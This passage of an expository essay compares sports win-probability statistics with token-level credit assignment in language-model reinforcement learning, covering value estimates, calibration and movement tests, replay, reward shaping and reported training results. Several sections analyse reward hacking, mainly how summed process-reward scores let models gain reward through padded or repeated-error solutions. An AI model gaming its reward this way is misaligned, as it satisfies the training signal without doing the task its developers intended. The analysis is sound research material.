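The adjustment lowers the typical error from 0.18 to 0.12 if the prefix's value and the average are both 0.5, but raises it from 0.11 to 0.15 if the value is 0.9 and the average is 0.5. It therefore hurts estimates most for unusually good or bad prefixes, which are the ones a developer most wants to find. It still helped in training, where a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems was 79.4% with the adjustment and 76.2% without it.

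Selecting the largest credits makes the error worse. Suppose 500 tokens all have a true credit of zero and every prefix has a value of 0.5. With eight rollouts per prefix, about two of the tokens would appear to change the value by at least 0.75. A developer who highlights the largest credits will therefore highlight many of the largest errors, unless they first check those credits with fresh rollouts. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing boundaries based on the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, not on rollout results. That uncertainty is only a rough guide to where the choice of token matters, with a rank correlation of about 0.27.

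### Two checks on the values

The usual test of predicted probabilities is calibration. A value model is calibrated if, among prefixes that it values at 0.7, about 70% of the responses win. Brill and colleagues point out in the expected-points paper that a calibrated model can still be very inaccurate. If half of all responses win, a model that values every prefix at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives every token zero credit. Calibration doesn't detect selection bias either. In the example above, the value of 0.62 for responses that open with "In short" is misleading, but it passes the test because 62% of those responses do win.

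*The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) describes a stricter standard called sequential calibration, which requires every probability to equal the chance of winning given everything known at that moment. It is difficult to tell from striking cases whether values meet this standard. In one basketball game, ESPN gave Chicago a 96.9% chance of winning, and Chicago lost. But if values are exact and change in small steps, about 3% of the losers in evenly matched games will have reached 96.9% at some point. Similarly, up to a third of losing responses that start with a 50% chance of winning will have reached 75% at some point, so one such collapse is no evidence that the values are wrong.

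A better test looks at how much the values move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a value v as v(1 − v), which is 0.25 at v = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If v′ is the next value, then

(v′ − v)² − [v(1 − v) − v′(1 − v′)] = (2v − 1)(v − v′).

If each value is the average of the values that can follow it, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average squared change equals the average fall in uncertainty. For a response whose value starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1 with a vote, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average.

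In the four-step answer, the steps' squared changes in value add up to 0.20. The vote adds 0.09 if the answer wins and 0.49 if it loses, so the total is 0.29 or 0.69. Neither total shows that the values are wrong, because the rule applies to the average over many responses written by the continuation policy.

Noise in the value estimates inflates the total. If errors at different prefixes are independent, each estimated prefix adds twice the variance of its error. Estimating four prefixes whose values are near 0.5 from eight rollouts each would add 0.25, doubling the total. A developer can estimate this excess from the rollouts and subtract it. The test is more informative for a fitted model, such as PPO's value function, whose errors are harder to predict.

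Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the win probabilities that FanGraphs published for 11,753 baseball games between 2006 and 2010. The total squared change averaged 0.232 per game, 7% less than it should have been given the uncertainty at the start. The discrepancy is small but far too large to be chance. They describe these probabilities as well calibrated, so the test found a fault that a calibration check would miss. One possible cause is that the method used only the current situation in each game, not the earlier play. Geopolitical forecasters had a larger error in the opposite direction. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified.

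The movement test also misses some errors. It can't detect an error in how a value changes from exactly 0.5, because 2v − 1 is then zero. A model that values every prefix at 0.5 also passes, since its only change comes at the vote and 0.5² is 0.25. In general, a model can ignore information and still pass, provided it does so consistently. Reward-model points have no natural scale, so when values are measured in points, the squared changes should add up, on average, to the variance of the final score rather than to a fixed total like 0.25.

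Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, recommend testing both calibration and total movement, and offer a filter that corrects excess movement without refitting the original model. They tried the filter on forecasts of professional basketball games. But a model that always outputs 0.5 passes both tests when half the responses win, so a developer also needs to compare some of the model's values with rollouts.

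### Replacing a token and replaying

The most direct check on a single credit is to replace the token, let the model finish both versions and compare the results. Zhang sets out when the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the token's effect:

- Both versions start from the same state, including anything relevant that the text doesn't record.
- Both the original token and its replacement are possible there and have a clear meaning.
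- The same policy finishes both versions, with the same length limit, the same judge and the same rules for randomness.

If the replacement is a fresh draw from the continuation policy, the average difference is the change in prefix value. Using the same random numbers for both versions can reduce the noise without changing what the comparison measures.

Logged responses involve no replays, so Zhang requires two further conditions. Each choice must have had some chance of occurring in the given state. Among cases in the same state, the choice must also be unrelated to how well either option would have turned out. The "In short" example breaks this second condition if the record doesn't show which model wrote the response, because the stronger model uses the phrase more often and also writes better endings.

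Zhang gives a counterexample to show how badly a text log can mislead when it omits something important. Suppose an agent uses a website that has a fault half the time. The agent can detect the fault, but the log doesn't include it. The agent retries when there is a fault, continues when there isn't, and always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log.

| Fault? | What the agent did | Result | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
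|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Continued | Success | Success | Failure |
| Yes | Retried | Success | Failure | Success |

In world A, always retrying would succeed every time and always continuing would succeed half the time, so retrying has an effect of +1/2. In world B, these success rates are reversed and the effect is −1/2. More logs would not show which world is real, because the log records only successes in both.

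Replay comes close to meeting Zhang's conditions for one response from a language model without tools, since the prefix contains almost everything that affects the continuation. The exception is the model's stored intermediate results, which developers usually recompute by feeding the text back in. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the software draws, and the rest of the response may then change completely.

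Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much credit estimates change when text is fed back into the model instead of continued from its stored state. The test used school mathematics problems with checkable answers. At tokens where the model had a close second choice, Matteson sampled continuations after the token and after the alternative, and took the difference in success rates as the credit. Matteson did this twice from the stored state and once after feeding the text back in, with the same random seeds each time.

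In the main experiment, with four continuations for each choice, the credit's sign differed between the two runs from the stored state at 15% of the tokens. Feeding the text back in raised this to 34%. These percentages exclude tokens whose credit was zero in all three runs, and they count a change between zero and nonzero as a change of sign. Across six setups, the increase was between 14 and 28 percentage points. It was between 7 and 21 points when Matteson counted only tokens with nonzero credit in the first run, which is probably the fairer comparison. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and few were between positive and negative.

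The extra errors averaged close to zero, so they should do little harm to a method that averages over many tokens. They matter more for picking out the important tokens. Matteson selected tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in either direction. Of the tokens selected in at least one of two runs, 84% were selected in both when both runs started from the stored state, but only 68% when one run used the text. For a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, the figures were 63% and 34%.

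Some software fixes this by doing the sums in the same order however it groups the work, though it runs more slowly. When Matteson used it, all three runs gave identical credits, but those credits can still be inaccurate. With four continuations for each choice, a credit has a standard error of about 0.35 when the odds of success are near even, and rerunning the continuations with the same seeds reproduces the same error.

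## Which faults of sports credit remain when the values are exact?

Even if a developer knew the exact value of every prefix under a stated continuation policy and judge, most of baseball fans' complaints about win probability added would still apply, because they concern how analysts use the values. In a staff discussion published by Baseball Prospectus, Colin Wyers accepts that one home run raised a team's chance of winning by 0.867, but he objects to giving the hitter all of the credit.

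### The same play at different moments

The player was Ichiro Suzuki of the Seattle Mariners, who were a run behind with two outs in the last half of the ninth inning. Mike Sweeney had just hit a double, which took him to second base and raised the team's chance of winning from 0.041 to 0.133. Suzuki then won the game with a home run. Sweeney got +0.092 and Suzuki got more than nine times as much, even though the Mariners would have lost immediately if Sweeney had made an out. Wyers complains that context works in only one direction, so Sweeney's double affects Suzuki's credit but nothing Suzuki does can affect Sweeney's.

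The moment also explains why the same single is worth 0.09 of a win in the first inning and 0.39 in the ninth. Plays matter more in close games, too. The Hardball Times calculated that in 2006 the average play changed the chance of winning nearly three times as much in one-run games as in ten-run games.

The same thing happens in text. Suppose a program accepts an answer only if all three of its dates are correct, and the model gets each date right half the time. In one answer, it gets all three right.

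| Date | Value before | Value after | Credit | Credit divided by the average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.125 | 0.25 | +0.125 | 1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 |

The dates are equally hard and equally necessary, but the third gets four times as much credit as the first. The last column removes this difference, as dividing by the leverage index does. A reader of the Baseball Prospectus discussion suggested comparing ratios instead. Sweeney multiplied the Mariners' chance by 3.2 and Suzuki by 7.5, so on a logarithmic scale Suzuki gets only 1.7 times as much credit. The three dates would get equal credit, because each one doubles the chance of success. But this works for only one side, because the other team's chance fell to zero and its pitcher would get infinite blame.

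Training needs neither adjustment. The third date can affect the result only if the first two are right, which happens in a quarter of answers. In the other answers its credit is zero, so the average size of its credit is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, the same as for the first date. Dividing by leverage would make training push four times as hard on the first date, because the first date would get full-sized credit in every answer and the third in only a quarter of them. Leverage can also be too small to divide by. Baseball Reference found that leverage rounded to zero for 1.4% of plays in 2008, and had to substitute an invented value.

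Dividing by leverage does measure how well a player handled the situation he was in, which is a reasonable thing to want to know. FanGraphs' *Putting WAR in Context* defends ignoring the situation altogether, as WAR (wins above replacement) mostly does, on the grounds that players don't create the situations they bat in and a home run shouldn't count as worthless because the team is losing 10–0. This defence is weaker for text, because the model wrote the prefix itself. For example, if the third date matters a great deal, that is because the same model got the first two right.

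### Who finishes the response

Sweeney's credit assumes that an average batter comes next. Suzuki was much better than average, so the Mariners' real chance after the double may have been higher than 0.133. But they were facing Mariano Rivera, one of the best relief pitchers, so their chance was probably lower than the tables implied both before and after the double. Using the actual players instead of average ones would change the credit for the hit.

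Teammates can also change how much is at stake. In 1996 Rivera usually pitched for the New York Yankees just before John Wetteland, who finished the games. Rivera pitched nearly twice as many innings and did better on most measures, but he earned only 1.2 more wins than Wetteland, 5.4 to 4.2. Wetteland's average leverage was 2.37, while Rivera's was 1.54. Wyers argues that Wetteland got credit for close games that Rivera had kept close. One reader replied that a worse pitcher in Rivera's place would also have let some comfortable leads become narrow, so Wetteland's leverage might not have fallen.

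VAEP, the play-value model for soccer, has a similar problem. Decroos and colleagues acknowledge that players can perform valuable actions more easily in a weaker league or alongside strong teammates. Among players born after the start of 1997, the best in the English and Spanish leagues was rated at 0.406 goals per 90 minutes, lower than the fifth best in the French, Dutch and Belgian leagues, who was rated at 0.495.

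A response has only one author, but the choice of continuation policy affects credit much as the choice of teammates does. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider a policy that makes K attempts to finish a mathematics solution and keeps a correct one if it finds one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a mistake lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1.

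| Attempts (K) | Value before the mistake | Value after it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

With 32 attempts, the policy nearly always recovers, so the mistake gets a credit near zero. It would also get a credit near zero under a very weak policy, which would fail either way. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a policy of medium strength that differs from the model in training. In their experiments on searching for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32 for the smallest model. The largest model did better with credits from a smaller model than with its own. They also show that adding a model's own exact advantages to the final reward pushes training in the same direction as the final reward alone.

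A credit thus reflects what the finishing model can do with a step, not whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point about step labels from rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by training separate process reward models on 860,000 samples with rollout labels, the same samples with labels from an AI judge, and 264,000 samples with human labels. They tested whether each model could find the first error in a flawed solution and pass a sound one. On a combined score out of 100, training on rollout labels gave 40.1, on the AI judge's labels 46.5, and on human labels 56.5.

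The order reversed when the same models had to pick the best of eight solutions. The model trained on rollout labels chose a solution with a correct final answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the model trained on human labels. This one-point gap is small, and sampling error in the rollout labels may explain part of the larger gap in finding errors. Still, we would expect this pattern if rollouts measure a solution's chance of reaching the correct answer and people judge whether its steps are correct.

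Dependence on a policy is less of a fault if the developer chooses a policy that suits the question. To compare several models, for example, the developer could use the same careful writer as the policy for all of them.

### Work that several tokens share

Baseball's rules for dividing the credit within a play are crude. Baseball Reference gives nearly all the credit to the batter and the pitcher, and for a double steal it gives all the credit to the runner in front. It acknowledges that the other runner has a strong claim, but considers dividing the credit too complex.

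Ken Funck of Baseball Prospectus describes the same problem with statistics that rate individual types of pitch. Suppose a pitcher throws eight fastballs past the batters, then gets the last batter to swing and miss at a slower pitch called a changeup. The statistics rate the changeup as his most effective pitch, though it probably worked because the batter expected another fastball.

Text has an advantage here because the prefix contains every earlier token, so if a set-up makes a good ending more likely, the value rises at the set-up. But the credit can still go to a surprising word. In the four-step answer, the false claim lowered the value to 0.30, and the correction raised it to 0.55. Suppose the model starts every correction with "However" and never uses the word at that point for anything else. The value then reaches 0.55 as soon as the model writes "However", so that word gets the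 whole +0.25 and the words that correct the claim get none.

A token can also get credit for revealing a decision the model made earlier. Many models write long private reasoning before the visible answer. Suppose the reasoning reaches the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and the visible answer always matches the reasoning. If the developer counts only the visible text as the prefix, the value is 0.6 before the first visible word, and a correct "No" gets +0.4. If the prefix includes the reasoning, the value is already 1 when the reasoning ends, and the same "No" gets 0.

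Including the reasoning solves the second problem. The model has nowhere else to keep a plan, since the prefix determines its internal state apart from small rounding differences. The first problem matters mainly to someone reading the credits, who can add them up over the sentence to get +0.25 for the whole correction. For training, "However" is a sensible place for the credit, because the model could still have continued without correcting itself at that point, and the correction follows once it has written the word.

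### What the response leaves out

VAEP values only actions on the ball. Decroos and colleagues point out that good defending often means standing where an opponent can't receive the ball. A defender who does this well throughout a match may have almost no recorded actions for VAEP to value.

A missing warning is the equivalent in text. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the model recommends bleach. An answer that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia wins 70% of its comparisons, and one without the warning wins 20%. Half the time, the model gives the warning right after mentioning bleach. If it doesn't, it adds the warning at the end 60% of the time.

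| Point in the answer | Chance that the warning will appear | Value | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the place for the first warning | 0.8 | 0.60 | |
| The answer moves on without it | 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| The answer ends without it | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

The first penalty falls on the token that starts the next instruction, and the second on the special token that ends the response. There may be nothing wrong with the next instruction, and the end token has no content. To find the fault, someone would have to compare this ending with others the model might have written.

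This is better than VAEP in one respect, because it penalizes the omission. A language model can leave something out only by writing a different token or by stopping, and both are actions that receive credit. The penalty on the end token also helps in training by making the model less likely to stop there without giving the warning.

The negative credit disappears if the model never gives the warning, because the value is then 0.20 from the beginning. If the continuation policy were a careful writer who always adds a missing warning, the value would stay at 0.70 until the answer ended, and the end token would get a credit of −0.50.

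### Errors that the response corrects

A baseball pitcher who fills the bases and then escapes without conceding a run gets the same total credit as one who gets three outs in a row. By Ruane's 1992 values, filling the bases with no outs loses the pitcher 2.429 − 0.482 = 1.947 runs of credit, and getting three outs from there gains 2.429. The total is +0.482, the same as for retiring the first three batters. Anyone watching would say the pitcher who got three outs in a row pitched better.

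The credits for a detour in a mathematics solution can also cancel completely when a program checks only the final answer. If a false step lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.3 and a correction brings it back to 0.6, the two steps receive credits of −0.3 and +0.3, which sum to zero.

Some researchers reject this way of valuing a false step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, if half of all continuations succeed but three-quarters of the successful ones correct the step, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.125. But the same continuation can then count as a success for one step and a failure for another, so the changes in score no longer add up to the final result.

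*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Once a solution contains an error, every later prefix counts as wrong, so a correction never receives credit. This rule suits finding the first error, but it seems too harsh for training a model that has to notice its own mistakes. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, and that rewards should therefore measure progress.

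Preferences partly solve the problem, because the judge reads the detour as well as the ending. The four-step answer had a value of 0.62 before the false claim and 0.55 after the correction. The two credits, −0.32 and +0.25, therefore add up to a loss of 0.07, which is roughly how much the detour counted against the answer with this judge. The loss would be zero with a judge who didn't mind the detour, and larger with one who distrusted the whole answer after seeing the mistake. The correction's +0.25 doesn't show this loss on its own, so the two credits are more informative together than either is alone.

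### Results, ability and intent

In 2012 the relief pitchers of the Baltimore Orioles earned 13.9 wins by win probability added, which The Hardball Times calls the best total of all time. They pitched well in general and were at their best when leverage was highest. In 2013 they earned 0.42, which ranked 21st in the major leagues. In seven of their ten most critical appearances that year, the pitcher lowered the team's chance of winning.

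Even with exact values, such totals wouldn't be a reliable guide to ability. FanGraphs notes that in 2017 Melky Cabrera added more win probability at bat than José Ramírez, although Cabrera's batting was slightly below average and Ramírez's was 48% above average. Cabrera's hits came at more important moments. Ben Clemens of FanGraphs says there is no evidence that hitters control when they hit their home runs.

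Results are an even weaker guide to intent. Baseball banned eight members of the Chicago White Sox for life after they were accused of taking gamblers' money to lose the 1919 World Series. One of them, Joe Jackson, got a hit in 37.5% of his official attempts in the series. As Klinger reported in *Evidence points to 'Shoeless' Joe's innocence*, the statistician Jay Bennett used a measure called player game percentage to work out how each play had affected the team's chances. By this measure, Jackson was the third most valuable White Sox player and the only one of the eight who had improved the team's chances. Bennett took this as support for the claim that Jackson hadn't tried to lose.

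The other evidence is hard to reconcile with Jackson's innocence. *An Ever-Changing Story* (Lamb, 2019) reports that Jackson told a grand jury under oath that he had joined the plot for a promised $20,000 and had received $5,000 before the fifth game. He also insisted that he had played to win, and later denied the plot altogether. But a judge who spoke to him before he testified recalled him saying that he had not played his best, though he had made no mistakes an ordinary person would notice.

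The total for the whole series may also be the wrong one to use. Lamb writes that most people think the plot lasted five games at most. In those games Jackson had six hits in 19 attempts and batted in no runs. A player who deliberately cut his chance of a hit to 25% would still get at least six hits in 19 attempts about a third of the time. Even a perfect account of what Jackson's hits did for his team couldn't show how hard he was trying.

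Credits for text don't show intent either. They measure a sentence's effect on the judge, whatever produced the sentence. If the judge can't tell real sources from invented ones, a sentence that cites either kind can get +0.15.

Defenders of win probability added reply that it was never meant to measure these things. The Hardball Times says it measures the story of a game, not a player's value. Clemens thinks it does measure one kind of value, how much a player actually helped the team win, but agrees that it predicts next season poorly. On either view, the Orioles' 13.9 wins were real, even though they didn't last.

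Training is meant to improve the next response, so it needs a measure closer to ability. Exact token credits partly provide one, because they exclude luck in the judge's vote and in everything written after the token. They can also separate a poor decision from a lucky result. Suppose a user asks for a date, and the model has narrowed the year to two candidates. An answer with the right year wins 90% of its comparisons, one with the wrong year wins 10%, and one that admits uncertainty wins 60%. The model admits uncertainty half the time, and otherwise picks one of the two years at random.

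The value falls from 0.55 at the start to 0.50 once the model has committed to a guess, so the decision to guess gets −0.05 whether the guess is right or wrong. The right year then gets +0.40. Uniform credit would reward the decision to guess whenever the guess was lucky. The +0.40 is useful for training on this question, since the right year will still be right next time, but it isn't evidence that the model can date other events.

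In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole solutions in mathematics and coding. They found that many correct answers were partly due to luck. When they took short, correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish again, it reached a correct answer only about 74% of the time. They therefore reward each solution with the average result of eight such continuations instead of its own result.

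One model trained this way scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% for ordinary GRPO. This is modest evidence, because the gap is about one problem in 30 and the researchers used scores on AIME problems to choose which version of each model to report. Where the researchers cut the reasoning made a large difference. Keeping a quarter of it or less made the model worse than before training, because the average mostly measured how hard the problem was. Keeping 99% of it gave a score of 90.6%, because the reasoning often already contained the answer and the average was almost the same as the original result.

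## What happens when a model is trained on the credits?

Training on the credits changes the model, because each credit makes a token more or less likely in later responses. A mistake in the credit formula can therefore have a lasting effect on how the model responds. Win probability added only describes games that have already been played. If it gives Ichiro Suzuki too much credit for a home run, he doesn't swing differently the next day.

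### Which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged?

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best way to do it. They described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It got a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. A soccer-playing robot got a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate.

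Their solution was potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in some function Φ of the state. For text, the state is the prefix. (If the learner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the bonus is γ times the new value of Φ minus the old one.) Over a response of T tokens, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero for every finished response, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. Every response to that prompt loses the same amount, so every policy's expected score does too, and the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them. With these bonuses, riding the bicycle in a circle would have earned nothing overall, because the loss on the way out would have cancelled the gain on the way back.

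Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in at least one possible environment.

The proof works for any Φ but covers only the best policy. Training usually stops well before reaching that policy, and the resulting model may depend a good deal on Φ.

### How training breaks the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the learner adds up all the rewards from a token onward. Suppose Φ counts commas and the final score is R. For a token after three commas, its own bonus, the later bonuses and the score add up to R − 3, whether or not the token is a comma. The 3 depends only on the prefix, so it doesn't favor any choice of token.

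Many schemes instead use each change directly as the token's credit. Every comma then gets +1, and the token that ends the response gets all the blame. Training on these credits would encourage commas and discourage the model from stopping. If the continuation policy is the model being trained, changes in prefix value don't have this problem, because they are the model's own advantages.

Limits on the size of credits can also break the guarantee. Suppose a false step in a mathematics solution lowers the chance of success by 0.3, and two corrections then raise it by 0.15 each. The three credits add up to zero. If the software caps every credit at 0.2 in either direction, the false step receives −0.2 while the corrections keep their full credit. The total is now +0.1, so a model could gain more credit by repeating the error and its corrections.

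*S2T-RLHF* proves that its shares add up to the original reward, but in training it caps them and mixes them with uniform credit, so the proof doesn't cover the credits the model learns from. Hu and colleagues note a similar limit in ProbePO. The method keeps each response's average credit per token the same as GRPO's, but this doesn't keep the update the same, because equal credit on different tokens affects the model differently.

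P2T, the method that spreads a process reward model's step scores over tokens, adds each step's score without subtracting the previous step's score. If two consecutive steps both score 0.8, P2T gives the second step's tokens about +0.8 again, whereas a rule based on changes in score would give the second step no credit.

### Advantages are safe to add up, but values are not

One choice of Φ turns the final score and the bonuses into familiar credits. Let Φ be the value of each prefix under some continuation policy μ, and zero once the response has ended. The final score plus the bonuses then gives each token its advantage under μ. Over a whole response, these advantages add up to the score minus the value of the prompt. If we average over the responses of a policy π, we get

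expected total advantage of π = expected score of π − expected score of μ.

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest expected score. Jia and colleagues prove this for any μ, however bad. If μ always fails, every unfinished response has a value of zero, and the last token gets the whole score. Maximizing those credits still leads to the best policy, but they are no more informative than the original judgment. Setlur and colleagues' advice to use a policy of medium strength concerns how fast the model learns, which the theorem doesn't address.

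Jia and colleagues' second theorem shows that action values can mislead. An action value, usually written Q, is the expected score after an action, without subtracting the expected score before it. For text, it is the value of the prefix that includes the new token. The proof uses a two-step example, which we can imagine as writing a letter. The model chooses a bold or safe opening, then a good or poor ending. The continuation policy always chooses the bold opening and the poor ending, so the letter's starting value is 0. The value is 0 after a bold opening and 0.50 after a safe one.

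| Opening | Ending | Score | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Good | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Bold | Poor | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Safe | Good | 0.67 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67 |
| Safe | Poor | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 |

A model that maximizes the sum of action values chooses the safe opening and the good ending, and scores 0.67 instead of 1. The sum counts the safe opening's 0.50 twice, once after the opening and again as part of the final score. The advantages count it once, so their totals match the scores.

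The error can grow with the length of the response. Suppose a partial solution already contains the key insight and has a 0.9 chance of success, and ten more sentences of redundant checking leave that chance unchanged. Each of those sentences has an advantage of zero but an action value of 0.9, so their action values add up to 9.

At any prefix, the two rules rank the possible next tokens in the same order, because they differ only by the value of that prefix. Action values therefore cause no problems when choosing among continuations of the same text, but they do when a learner adds them up along a response.

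With estimated advantages, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Jia and colleagues' proof shows that the trained policy can fall short of the best one by up to

2 × H × √C × ε + (shortfall in maximizing the estimated rewards).

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the typical error of the estimated advantages. C measures how much more often any policy could visit a step than that step appears in the data used to measure ε. With H = 20, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, a term that large allows almost any outcome, and C would be far larger for text.

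### Rewards that models learned to collect

Developers can easily make this mistake with process reward models for mathematics, because these models score every step and a standard learner adds up the scores. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which total 2.6. A wrong solution with nine harmless but useless steps at 0.9 and one false step at 0.1 totals 8.2.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this adding up as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. When they trained on summed scores, training collapsed almost immediately. Their method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that step to the end. Under this rule, the first step of the sound solution gets a credit of 0.8, and the first step of the padded one gets 0.1. Training with the minimum was about as effective as training on checked final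 answers and took 30% as many training steps. The best results came from also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding but introduces a different bias. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution may be one with very few steps. Correcting a mistake also can't make up for its low score.

A search can exploit errors in token rewards even without further training. In 2024, for example, the widest beam searches on a DPO model produced longer summaries that won less often.

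### Finer credit for preferences

The best direct evidence on preferences comes from *S2T-RLHF*. It trains Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of how helpful and harmless responses are. The baseline is ordinary PPO with the same reward model and number of training steps. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers from the two trained models and preferred the new method's answer in 53% of pairs and the baseline's in 36.5%, with ties in the rest.

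The paper also trained versions with simpler rules for dividing the reward and compared each one with ordinary PPO.

| Division among sentences | Division within a sentence | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Equal | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| Equal | Learned weights | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| By sentence length | Learned weights | 51.1% | 41.3% |
| Bargaining | Weights from a simpler network | 52.9% | 38.5% |
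| Bargaining | Learned weights (full method) | 53.3% | 38.3% |

Every version beat the baseline, but these results don't clearly support the paper's case for sentences over tokens. Weighting only the tokens unequally gave a lead of 12.6 points, while weighting only the sentences unequally gave 9.4. In direct comparisons, which of these two versions came closer to the full method depended on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by 7. With a larger reward model, it beat them by 5 and 9 points.

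The case for sentences rests more on stability. At about three times the usual learning rate, the reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the training in runs that used attention weights or Shapley values to divide it up. It stayed comparatively steady with *S2T-RLHF*'s method, but the paper presents this as a single illustrative case. Over three runs at the normal learning rate, the training objective fluctuated in early training by an average of 0.011 per step with ordinary PPO and 0.001 with the full method. The reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, are both larger than the difference between those averages.

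The comparison also gave the full method more training time. Each of its steps took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO, mainly because the reward model had to score altered versions of every sentence. In the same time, ordinary PPO could have run about 80% more steps. The published win rates don't show whether those extra steps would have helped. They might not have, since long training against a reward model can make answers worse.

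The result held with other models. With Gemma-2-2B, the full method won 58.1% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 28.4%, and with Qwen3-4B it won 56.8% and lost 29.8%. Its advantage over other fine-grained methods was less consistent. When the larger reward model judged the responses, the full method beat the Shapley method on four of five sets of test prompts, but beat the attention method on only three.

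### Finer credit in mathematics

Hu and colleagues compared ProbePO with GRPO, which gives every token of a response the same credit. They ran both methods for the same number of training steps on the same problems, whose answers a program could check. They also tested SPO-tree, which estimates credit for segments of a solution by branching the solution into several continuations. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

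| Model | GRPO | SPO-tree | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 17.6% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.3% | 38.4% | 41.1% |

ProbePO beat GRPO on all 18 combinations of model and test set, but finer credit doesn't guarantee a better model, even when answers can be checked. SPO-tree, which also gives finer credit than GRPO, did worse than GRPO on average with two of the three models. VinePPO, which estimates a value at every step boundary, averaged 17.3% starting from the same DeepSeekMath model, slightly below GRPO. It used about ten times as many extra continuations as ProbePO and four times as much computing time, 944 GPU-hours against 231.

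ProbePO also beat GRPO when both had equal training time. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method for about 11 hours on the same eight GPUs. ProbePO averaged 41.0% and GRPO 39.1%. This 1.95-point gain is smaller than the 2.85 points in the table, but it is better evidence because it accounts for the time spent on the extra rollouts.

The averages give each of the six test sets equal weight, whatever its size. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but Qwen3-4B's rise in accuracy on it, from 12.1% to 17.5%, accounts for nearly a third of the 2.85-point average gain. Random variation in the sampled answers is a small concern, because Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each AIME problem. Random variation between training runs is a larger concern, because the main comparison gives one result per method rather than a spread over repeated runs.

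Wu and colleagues report larger gains for P2T. On seven mathematics test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% after GRPO training and 50.6% when they added a process reward model's step scores. Spreading those scores unevenly over the tokens added another 3.2 points, bringing the average to 53.8%. In a test with a smaller model, P2T also reached GRPO's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the training steps.

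P2T used a process reward model and GRPO didn't, so the first 2.6 points aren't evidence for a better split of the original verdict. When all eight attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, but P2T's step scores still provide a signal. Accuracy also depended on the process reward model, ranging from 50.0% to 53.8% across three different ones.

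The last 3.2 points are harder to explain. P2T multiplies a token's step score by 1 plus half the token's share of the influence in its step. The shares add up to one, so in a step of 50 tokens the average multiplier is only 1.01. A token with a fifth of its step's influence gets a multiplier of 1.1. It would be surprising if such small changes improved accuracy by more than the step scores did. They might, if a few tokens decide most solutions and the effect builds up over hundreds of updates. But Wu and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so we can't tell how much accuracy would vary if they repeated the training.

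### Turns or tokens for agents

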